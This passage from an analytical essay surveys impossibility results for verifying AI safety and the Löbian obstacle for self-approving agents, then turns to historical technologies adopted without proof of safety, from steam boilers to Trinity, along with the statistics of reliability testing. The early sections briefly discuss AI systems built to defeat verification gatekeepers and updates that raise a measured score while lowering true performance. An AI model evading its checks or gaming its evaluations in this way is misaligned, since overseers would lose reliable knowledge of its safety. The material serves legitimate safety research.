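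Under these assumptions, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation of "never open the safe", because running an unsafe program long enough will show it opening the safe. But no rulebook, however long, can provide evidence for every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For "answer every request eventually", the gatekeeper can't always confirm compliance, because there is always another request to come, and also can't always confirm a violation, because a program that has not answered may just be slow. Neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed for a rule that a program's published report must not depend on a secret, either.

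For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle also constructs a program that never opens the safe but that the rulebook does not approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound rulebook cannot approve this program, because the program would then open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the safe stays shut. Adding the program to the rulebook does not solve the problem, because the expanded rulebook fails to approve another such program.

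Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. A gatekeeper can run a program for its whole time limit and watch what it does. But a gatekeeper that answers sooner cannot always be right, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and, if any time is left, do the opposite of the prediction. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them. The one that ran each program for the full time limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong. Limited memory does little to make checking easier, because a computer with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90, far too many to examine one by one.

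Programs like these are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. This is somewhat reassuring if the programs come from a careless author, but much less so if they come from an AI system that is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

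### Incompressible behaviour

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion with a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list of results will print it.

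Hasan treats an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single record. The record's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system, once *n* is above some threshold, the system cannot prove of any particular record that it both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than *n*. Suppose the system could prove this of some record when *n* is a million. A program could search through the system's proofs until it found one like this, and then print the record. Apart from a fixed amount of code for the search, the program needs only the number *n*, which takes 20 bits to write down. If the fixed code is much shorter than a million bits, the whole program is too, which contradicts the proof that the record's complexity is greater than a million.

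The theorem rules out proving that a record is both compliant and highly complex. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity, but this does not follow, because a verifier only needs to prove compliance. For example, a record of a million random requests to the drug pump, with the total after each one, may have no short description, but a computer can still check it by comparing each total with 10. Hasan's recommendation that AI systems attach a proof to each output is sensible and does not depend on this conclusion.

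### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. Their definitions are very strict:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

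In the simplest version of the proof, an AI system called A judges whether programs always halt. The proof uses a program that runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A answers that the program halts, and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it cannot answer that the program halts, because that answer would be false, so the program does halt. People who trust A can follow this argument to prove that the program halts, but A can never give that answer, so it is not an AGI under the paper's definition.

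One contrived problem is enough to disqualify A, however many useful ones it solves. People would have the same difficulty with a program that loops forever if Alice ever declares that it halts, and otherwise halts. Alice could not correctly declare that it halts, although her colleagues could, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The definition of safety is also unusual, since a system that gave accurate instructions for making a weapon would count as safe because its statements are true. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers, but they acknowledge that the result might not apply to more practical definitions of safety and trust.

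### Approving updates

A proof about a program may no longer apply after the program is updated. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raised this objection to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but proves that for some methods of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next modification will preserve its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe.

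Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This again mistakes a result about all systems taken together for a result about each one. A program could replace itself every night with a version that prints the next whole number and has no access to the safe. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but a simple induction would prove that every version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita does note that the result does not show self-modifying systems to be unsafe.

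In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each update an AI system proposes. They proved that no gate can, in general, accept every real improvement and reject everything else, because an update can contain a copy of the gate and behave well only if the gate rejects it. This holds even for gates that make random choices and are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. They also proved that no procedure can always find an improvement when the list of proposals contains one. They checked their main theorems in Lean.

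A gate can still be sound if it is allowed to reject some good updates. It can also be exactly right about a score it can compute, such as performance over a fixed number of steps. But Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates that each raise the measured score while lowering true performance. For example, suppose a gate measures a trading program's profit in its first hour, and each update adds £1 to that profit but loses £2 later. The gate would approve every update, even though each one reduces total profit by £1.

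### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI hoped that an AI system could approve its own rewrites by proving that each one preserves its goals. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models this with agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then approve others like themselves, like tiles repeating a pattern. The most direct design fails because of Löb's theorem (1955).

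Let T be a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, that is powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P." If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and from these it proves P. T can prove this implication itself. Now suppose T can also prove "if T proves P, then P is true". Then T can prove "if T proves L, then P", which is L. Since T has now proved L, it can prove that it has done so, and P follows.

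Now consider an agent that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. The agent must prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will face situations that the agent cannot foresee.
3. It does know that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
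4. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every possible action.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T already proves that the action is safe.
6. T would therefore have to prove every possible action safe, including dangerous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

The agent cannot approve the successor this way, even though the successor reasons exactly as the agent does. It seems odd that the agent trusts its own proofs enough to act on them but cannot trust the same proofs when its successor finds them. Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

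### Partial ways round it

The agent can use a stronger system than its successor. If the successor uses T, the agent can use T plus the axiom "everything T proves is true", which lets it approve the successor. But the successor can then approve only agents that use a weaker system than T. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms, each added on top of the last, has none left after 100 generations, so this works only if the designers know roughly how many rewrites to expect.

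Designers might instead try an endless series of systems in which every agent can trust the next. This can lead to the procrastination paradox, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) includes among the open problems for agents that reason about themselves. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and today or tomorrow will do equally well. It proves that its successor will make sure somebody presses the button, so it leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

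Another option is to give the successor less freedom. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act. The first agent can then check each proof before acting on it, so it doesn't need to trust the successor's judgement in general. A machine that rewrites itself could, similarly, be allowed to change only certain parts of its code. A successor restricted in this way can speed up the search for proofs, but it cannot act alone in situations that the first agent never considered.

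The logic itself can also change. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on rules that seem harmless, such as the rule that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become contradictory once they allow self-referential sentences. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the contradictions, but adopting them means giving up some of the standard assumptions about how a rational agent reasons.

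Finally, an agent can rely on probability instead of proof. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that its successor's conclusions are always right, but not from believing that they are probably right. Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, would keep their properties from one generation to the next. However, the agent's confidence in its successor depends on its own probabilities, and if those are badly wrong, it may approve a dangerous successor.

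## Case histories of technologies introduced without proof

The argument from precedent works only for technologies whose failures people can survive, notice and correct. Steamboat owners, aircraft makers, weapons designers and molecular biologists all went ahead without proof of safety, and their cases differ in all three respects.

### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt thought the danger of explosion was unacceptable and campaigned against high-pressure engines. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built them anyway. The engines first became common on steamboats, where boilers began to explode, scalding passengers to death or blowing them overboard to drown.

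The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson tells the history of steam boiler explosions in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers of the time knew a lot about how steam behaved in the cylinder but very little about how pressure built up in a boiler, or why boilers burst. They relied on a safety valve, which released steam when the pressure got too high, and a plug of soft metal that was supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames the lack of scientific understanding and the designers' assumption that owners and operators would be careful and competent. Many operators had little training, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

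When the House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure steamboat engines in 1824, its members had almost no information about engines or boilers, and the resolution died, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a later bill, said that nearly all steamboat owners were men of the highest integrity. He added that he had travelled widely without an accident and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

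In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. From 1831 to 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache tested the popular theories of why boilers exploded, sometimes by blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further, contrary to the theory that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. Finally, they showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, which made its strength and upkeep more important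 than many people had thought.

The Franklin Institute published its first report on the experiments in 1836, in a print run of 500 copies. Hardly anyone on the rivers read it, and confusion about the causes of explosions continued for another decade. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

Meanwhile, boatmen were solving part of the problem without the theory. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, but the fires kept burning. The water level dropped and the exposed metal weakened. Boatmen had long known that low water and explosions went together, although they could not explain why. Shortly before 1852, many boats acquired a separately driven "doctor pump", which kept the boilers full at the dock.

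Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to look at each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria. Their only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a careful look at a boiler was close to useless without a pressure test. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

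The 1852 law was much more specific. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 psi. Boats needed an adequate water supply and a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. Makers had to use iron plate stamped with its quality, and engineers and pilots had to hold licences.

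The historian John G. Burke told this story in 1966 as one of failed self-regulation, followed by increasingly enlightened laws. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, checked it against the number of miles that people travelled on the western rivers. Multiplying their accident rates by their mileage gives these totals:

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
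|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 282 | 0.47 |
| 1851 | 1,792 | 10 | 150 | 0.08 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 111 | 0.04 |

Between 1825 and 1851, annual steamboat deaths rose fivefold while the risk per mile fell by 86%. Most of that improvement came before any effective regulation. Langlois and colleagues attribute it to better equipment and practice, and perhaps to a decline in the number of owners per boat, which gave each owner more reason to train and supervise the crew.

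They found no effect from the 1838 law, but a clear one from the 1852 law. They estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853 and about 1.7 times the actual rate in 1860. These estimates rest on only eight years of data after the law, and the new pumps and better water gauges, which were spreading at about the same time, probably caused some of the reduction.

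The 1852 law did not cover locomotives or factories, whose boilers kept exploding. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had begun enforcing high standards in the late nineteenth century. American insurers took on some of the regulation that the government had not. According to Design World, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sent out inspectors who set high standards for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its general boiler code in 1915, more than a century after the first high-pressure engines.

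Nobody could have proved steamboat boilers safe in 1830, because the leading theories of why they exploded were wrong. A valid proof based on the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions would not have protected anyone. Experiments, practical repairs and enforced testing together made the boilers safer. This approach worked because each explosion destroyed only one boat, and everyone else could learn from it.

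Leveson compared those boilers with software that controls dangerous machinery, which she thought was also developing faster than the science behind it. In one of her examples, the computerised shutdown system of a Canadian nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code, so engineers could apply formal verification as well as ordinary tests. The equivalent British system had about 100,000 lines and also handled normal control of the reactor, which broke an old rule that safety devices should be independent of the controls. She considered formal methods unproven too, because hardly anyone had tested experimentally whether programmers who used them produced safer software, and she pointed out that no one could answer that question with mathematics alone.

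### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a much greater pressure difference. Every flight stretched the metal skin and let it relax again. Repeated stretching can crack metal at loads it would easily survive once, which is called fatigue.

De Havilland had better evidence than any boilermaker. Its engineers calculated that the stress in the cabin skin around the windows was well below what the metal could bear. They tested a section of cabin at twice its working pressure and reasoned that a cabin strong enough to pass would not fail from fatigue in normal use. In 1953, when fatigue was causing concern in other aircraft, they also pressurised a test section repeatedly. It lasted about 16,000 cycles, many more than an airliner was likely to fly.

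On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its fleet. Investigators did not yet know the cause, so engineers made dozens of modifications to address every explanation that seemed plausible, including fire. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

This time, the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough put a complete Comet in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. Water barely compresses, so a crack would not make the cabin blow apart and destroy the evidence. The cabin split at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including those made before the test. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights and the one lost near Naples only 900. Wreckage that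 the Royal Navy recovered from the seabed off Elba showed the same kind of failure.

The calculation was wrong because it averaged the stress over an area of skin near the window. Farnborough's measurements showed that the stress at the corner itself was about 70% of the metal's breaking strength, far too high for a part that has to survive thousands of flights.

The less obvious mistake was in the fatigue test, for which De Havilland used a section of cabin that had already been tested at twice the working pressure. That earlier test had slightly but permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched parts, which offset some of the tension in every later cycle. This accidentally made the specimen much more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers.

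The two methods appeared to confirm each other, but both were wrong about the same few centimetres of metal. A formal proof based on de Havilland's figure for the stress would probably not have revealed the problem either. Like the proof about the drug pump with a faulty sensor, it would have been a correct deduction from an inaccurate model of the world.

De Havilland redesigned the aircraft with thicker skin and rounder windows, and the Comet 4 began flying across the Atlantic in 1958. Manufacturers started fatigue-testing whole airframes and designing structures in which one crack could not tear the cabin open. Investigators could find the cause because they had wreckage, identical aircraft to test, and the power to ground the fleet while they worked. Even so, after the first crash they were confident enough to let the fleet fly again before they knew the cause.

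### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might burn the whole atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium project in Chicago. Compton later called the possibility the "ultimate catastrophe", as quoted in Nautilus.

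Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not strictly rule it out. The Trinity test exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote the best-known version of the safety argument in a secret report numbered LA-602. The physicists had probably used similar reasoning before the test, but the report recorded the argument after the decision had been made.

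The report treats ignition as a question of income and spending. Consider a region of very hot air. Fusion adds energy to it at a rate that depends on temperature, because faster nuclei are more likely to overcome their electrical repulsion and collide. The region also loses energy, mainly because the electrons in hot air give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and air is transparent enough for those X-rays to escape. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The authors called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor:

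safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

At a factor of 1, the air could just keep itself hot, and below 1 it would burn. The factor varies with temperature, so the calculation had to cover the whole range.

They deliberately chose assumptions that made ignition look more likely than they thought it was. Lacking measurements, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that the likely reactions could release. At moderate temperatures, the air would still lose energy thousands of times faster than it gained it. The margin shrank as the temperature rose. At its smallest, slightly above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), the air would lose energy about 1.6 times as fast as fusion supplied it.

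That margin is thin on its own, and it would have disappeared if fusion had released 1.6 times as much energy as the authors assumed. A second argument was much stronger. The particles from each fusion travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a fire in a smaller region would lose most of its energy to the cold air outside. A sphere of that radius contains about 3 × 10^31 nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone takes about 4.7 × 10^32 MeV. That is the energy of roughly 18,000 megatons of TNT, or nearly a million Trinity bombs. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet test of 1961, released about 50 megatons.

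The abstract, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces in part, adds that in a large enough volume of hot air, electrons also pass energy to the light around them, which would make a chain reaction "impossible". The report concludes more cautiously that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allows a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way that it did not analyse. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. It describes further work as highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

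The physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar worry with Bethe in March 1946, before the first underwater test. He wrote that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what might happen far beyond existing knowledge, and that an outsider would find the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe very weak. He acknowledged that he was no expert in nuclear physics. But his concern was that the calculations might have left something out, and more exact calculations of the known reactions could not fully answer it.

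In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Nobody has found such a calculation, and LA-602 contains no probability. Bethe denied that there had been any real chance of igniting the atmosphere. In the 1991 interview used for Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that Konopinski's work had settled the matter.

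In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse, without directly telling the young physicists who used it why. The experiments showed that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear explosion under any circumstances. Igniting an ocean would require about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. Michael Wiescher told Advanced Science News, in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, that the early testers did not know how reliable their models were, although in hindsight the models were pretty good.

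LA-602 is closer to a proof than anything the boilermakers or de Havilland had. It starts from stated premises, covers every temperature and assumes the more dangerous case wherever data are missing. It still rests on the authors' judgement that they had thought of every reaction that mattered.

### Castle Bravo

That kind of judgement failed in the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, when the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was about 15.

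The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium, which has two natural isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction. They expected the lithium-7, about 60% of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing, because they assumed it would absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which decays far too slowly to matter in an explosion. But when a fast enough neutron hits lithium-7, the nucleus breaks up into helium, tritium and another neutron. The lithium-7 therefore produced large amounts of extra tritium. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

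Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test in March 1954 landed on inhabited atolls, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. The wind contributed to the contamination, but it was much worse because the bomb was two and a half times as powerful as expected. The military greatly enlarged the danger zone for the remaining tests, and the international outcry that followed helped bring about the partial test ban of 1963.

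Other predictions in the same series were also poor. The bomb Romeo, exploded later in March, yielded 11 megatons, while the original estimate was 4. Koon's designers expected one megaton, but it yielded about a tenth of that.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats the Bravo yield and atmospheric ignition as two important calculations about thermonuclear reactions, of which the physicists got the first wrong and the second right. Bravo's error was a factor of 2.5, while the lowest safety factor in LA-602 was only 1.6. An error that large in the wrong part of the ignition calculation would have eliminated the safety margin.

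The two calculations had different purposes, though. Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, so their estimate could be too low or too high, as Romeo and Koon show. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they exaggerated the danger at each step. In their separate argument about the size of the heated region, the shortfall was a factor of nearly a million, which an error like Bravo's would not have closed. But Bravo does show that very able physicists, with nine more years of experience and far better data, could leave an important reaction out of a calculation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had admitted in LA-602 that they too might have missed something.

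### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, but they could not calculate the danger of doing so. They usually grew this recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents with DNA that could enter *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

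In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off voluntarily on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was inserting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They had no evidence that such experiments were dangerous and said their concern was about potential risk. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium.

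About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead, under precautions that matched the hazard they judged each type of experiment to carry. A few experiments were too dangerous to do at all with the methods then available. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976, with two kinds of containment:

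- *Physical containment* had four levels, from ordinary good laboratory practice up to sealed cabinets in isolated buildings with filtered air.
- *Biological containment* relied on crippled bacteria. At the middle of its three levels, no more than one cell in 100 million could be able to keep the inserted DNA going outside the laboratory.

The NIH relied on qualitative judgement when it assigned experiments to containment levels. It required stricter containment for DNA from monkeys and apes than for DNA from frogs or insects, reasoning that a virus hidden in a close relative's DNA was more likely to infect people. This was plausible, but nobody had measured the difference in risk.

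Scientists then began to test the assumptions. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it died out in their guts within days. In 1979 a team at the NIH reported experiments that tested directly for the feared outcome. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Researchers had also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria usually could not use those genes without help.

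The NIH began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA research in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. The technique was by then producing human insulin. Some of the scientists who had called for a moratorium on some of these experiments, including James Watson, later considered it an overreaction.

The absence of accidents does not settle whether Watson was right, since there may have been no hazard or the rules may have prevented a disaster. The polyoma experiment is better evidence because it could have revealed a hazard. The researchers did it under the strictest containment, so anything dangerous it produced would have stayed in the building.

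The relaxation was partly a response to evidence, but biologists were also eager to get on with their work and lobbied against laws that would have restricted them more. The Asilomar meeting had also left out biological weapons and most ethical questions. Even so, this is the only one of these cases in which the people developing a technology stopped before anyone had been hurt. They were able to stop because the field was small, the delay was short, and they were not under wartime pressure.

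### What survival can show

Senator Benton, who had never been in a steamboat accident, was relying on a biased sample, because passengers killed by boiler explosions could not report their experience. His safe journeys were compatible with a wide range of risks, and the total number of explosions would have been a much better guide.

Lists of past technologies that turned out well are biased towards those still in use, such as aircraft and vaccines. People are less likely to mention hydrogen airships, asbestos insulation or leaded petrol, which also came into use without a proof of safety and which most countries eventually gave up. Asbestos and lead harmed people for decades before governments acted. Historians have the opposite bias, because they write about the *Moselle* and the Comet and ignore machines that never caused trouble. Neither kind of list shows how often a new technology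 turns out to be safe.

The bias is strongest for disasters that would kill everybody. Suppose humanity runs ten experiments, each with a 50% chance of ending the world. The chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. But if people survive, they will look back on a perfect record, just as they would if the experiments had been harmless. Nobody can observe the other outcome, so some philosophers conclude that a record of survival is little or no evidence of how dangerous the past was.

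The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that this goes too far. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and they all miss. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, the physicists who lived through the Trinity test learned something from surviving it.

They did not learn much, though. Suppose a physicist gave equal odds to two theories, one on which a bomb could never ignite the air and one on which each explosion had a 10% chance of doing so. A single safe test would raise the probability of the first theory only from 50% to about 53%. The more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere since then are much stronger evidence, if Leslie is right. But they could not have helped anyone decide whether to carry out the first one, and they are too few to distinguish a risk of zero from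 a risk of one in a million.

Evidence that does not depend on survival avoids the dispute. The Oak Ridge physicists would have survived to record their results whether or not nitrogen fused easily. Bravo's designers likewise lived to learn that their estimate was wrong. Bravo is therefore a better guide than Trinity to how far physicists' calculations about a new weapon can be trusted, even though Trinity was the test with global stakes.

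Ozone depletion is the best-known example of a harm that is global but not fatal to everyone, and its severity depended partly on luck. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before chemists realised in 1974 that the chlorine in them could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, in time for the ozone layer to recover. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen later pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead, the world would have faced catastrophic ozone loss in the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

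Trinity is the closest precedent for a first trial that might have ended life on Earth, and in some ways it was an easy case. The feared outcome was simple to define, since the air would either burn or not. It depended on a few physical quantities, and LA-602 could use a pessimistic value for each. A bomb also has no goals and does not respond to its designers' precautions. A similar argument would be much harder to construct for a danger that could arise in many ways, or for one that nobody could define precisely.

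Physicists could also test the most doubtful premise without exploding a bomb, by firing nitrogen nuclei at each other in an accelerator, a few at a time. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oppenheimer and Compton had concluded in 1942 that they needed further experiments to confirm that the atmosphere was safe. Physicists did not make the measurements until the 1950s, after the United States had exploded its bomb in 1945.

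## Probability estimates and the limits of testing

LA-602 argued that the atmosphere would not burn, but gave no probability that this conclusion was wrong. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants now often ask for a probability when they assess a possible disaster. The manufacturer has to show that the disaster is rare enough, not prove that it is impossible. The best-known limit is in the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners, which requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight.

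That limit is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that if a system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years. An airliner has many such systems, so the combined risk would be higher.

### The rule of three

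The simplest way to show that failures are rare is to run a system many times and see none. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failing, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so a tester can reject any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

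(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, at most about one in 20 such series of trials would have no failures.

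Testers need 3 billion hours without a failure to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years with a single unit, or 340 years with a thousand units running side by side, and any failure would mean still more testing.

Engineers avoid this problem for hardware by testing the parts separately and multiplying their failure probabilities. Suppose a hydraulic pump fails once in 100,000 hours. A hundred pumps running for 3,000 hours, or about four months, can support that figure if none of them fails. If an aircraft has two pumps and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, well within the limit of one in a billion. Independence is a reasonable assumption for pumps that wear out separately, but not for two pumps with the same design mistake. The one-in-a-billion requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini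 describe it, did not cover software faults.

### Software that must almost never fail

Software fails when an input exposes a mistake in the program, not because it wears out. Every copy contains the same mistake, so a second copy gives no protection against it. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, asked whether any practical amount of testing could show that a program was reliable enough to fly an aircraft (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

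If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, to see it fail once. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years on average.

Programmers also fix the mistakes they find, so a program should improve during testing. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to predict how reliable the corrected program will be. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on each input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because testers would notice it only when it caused a failure, which would hardly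 ever happen.

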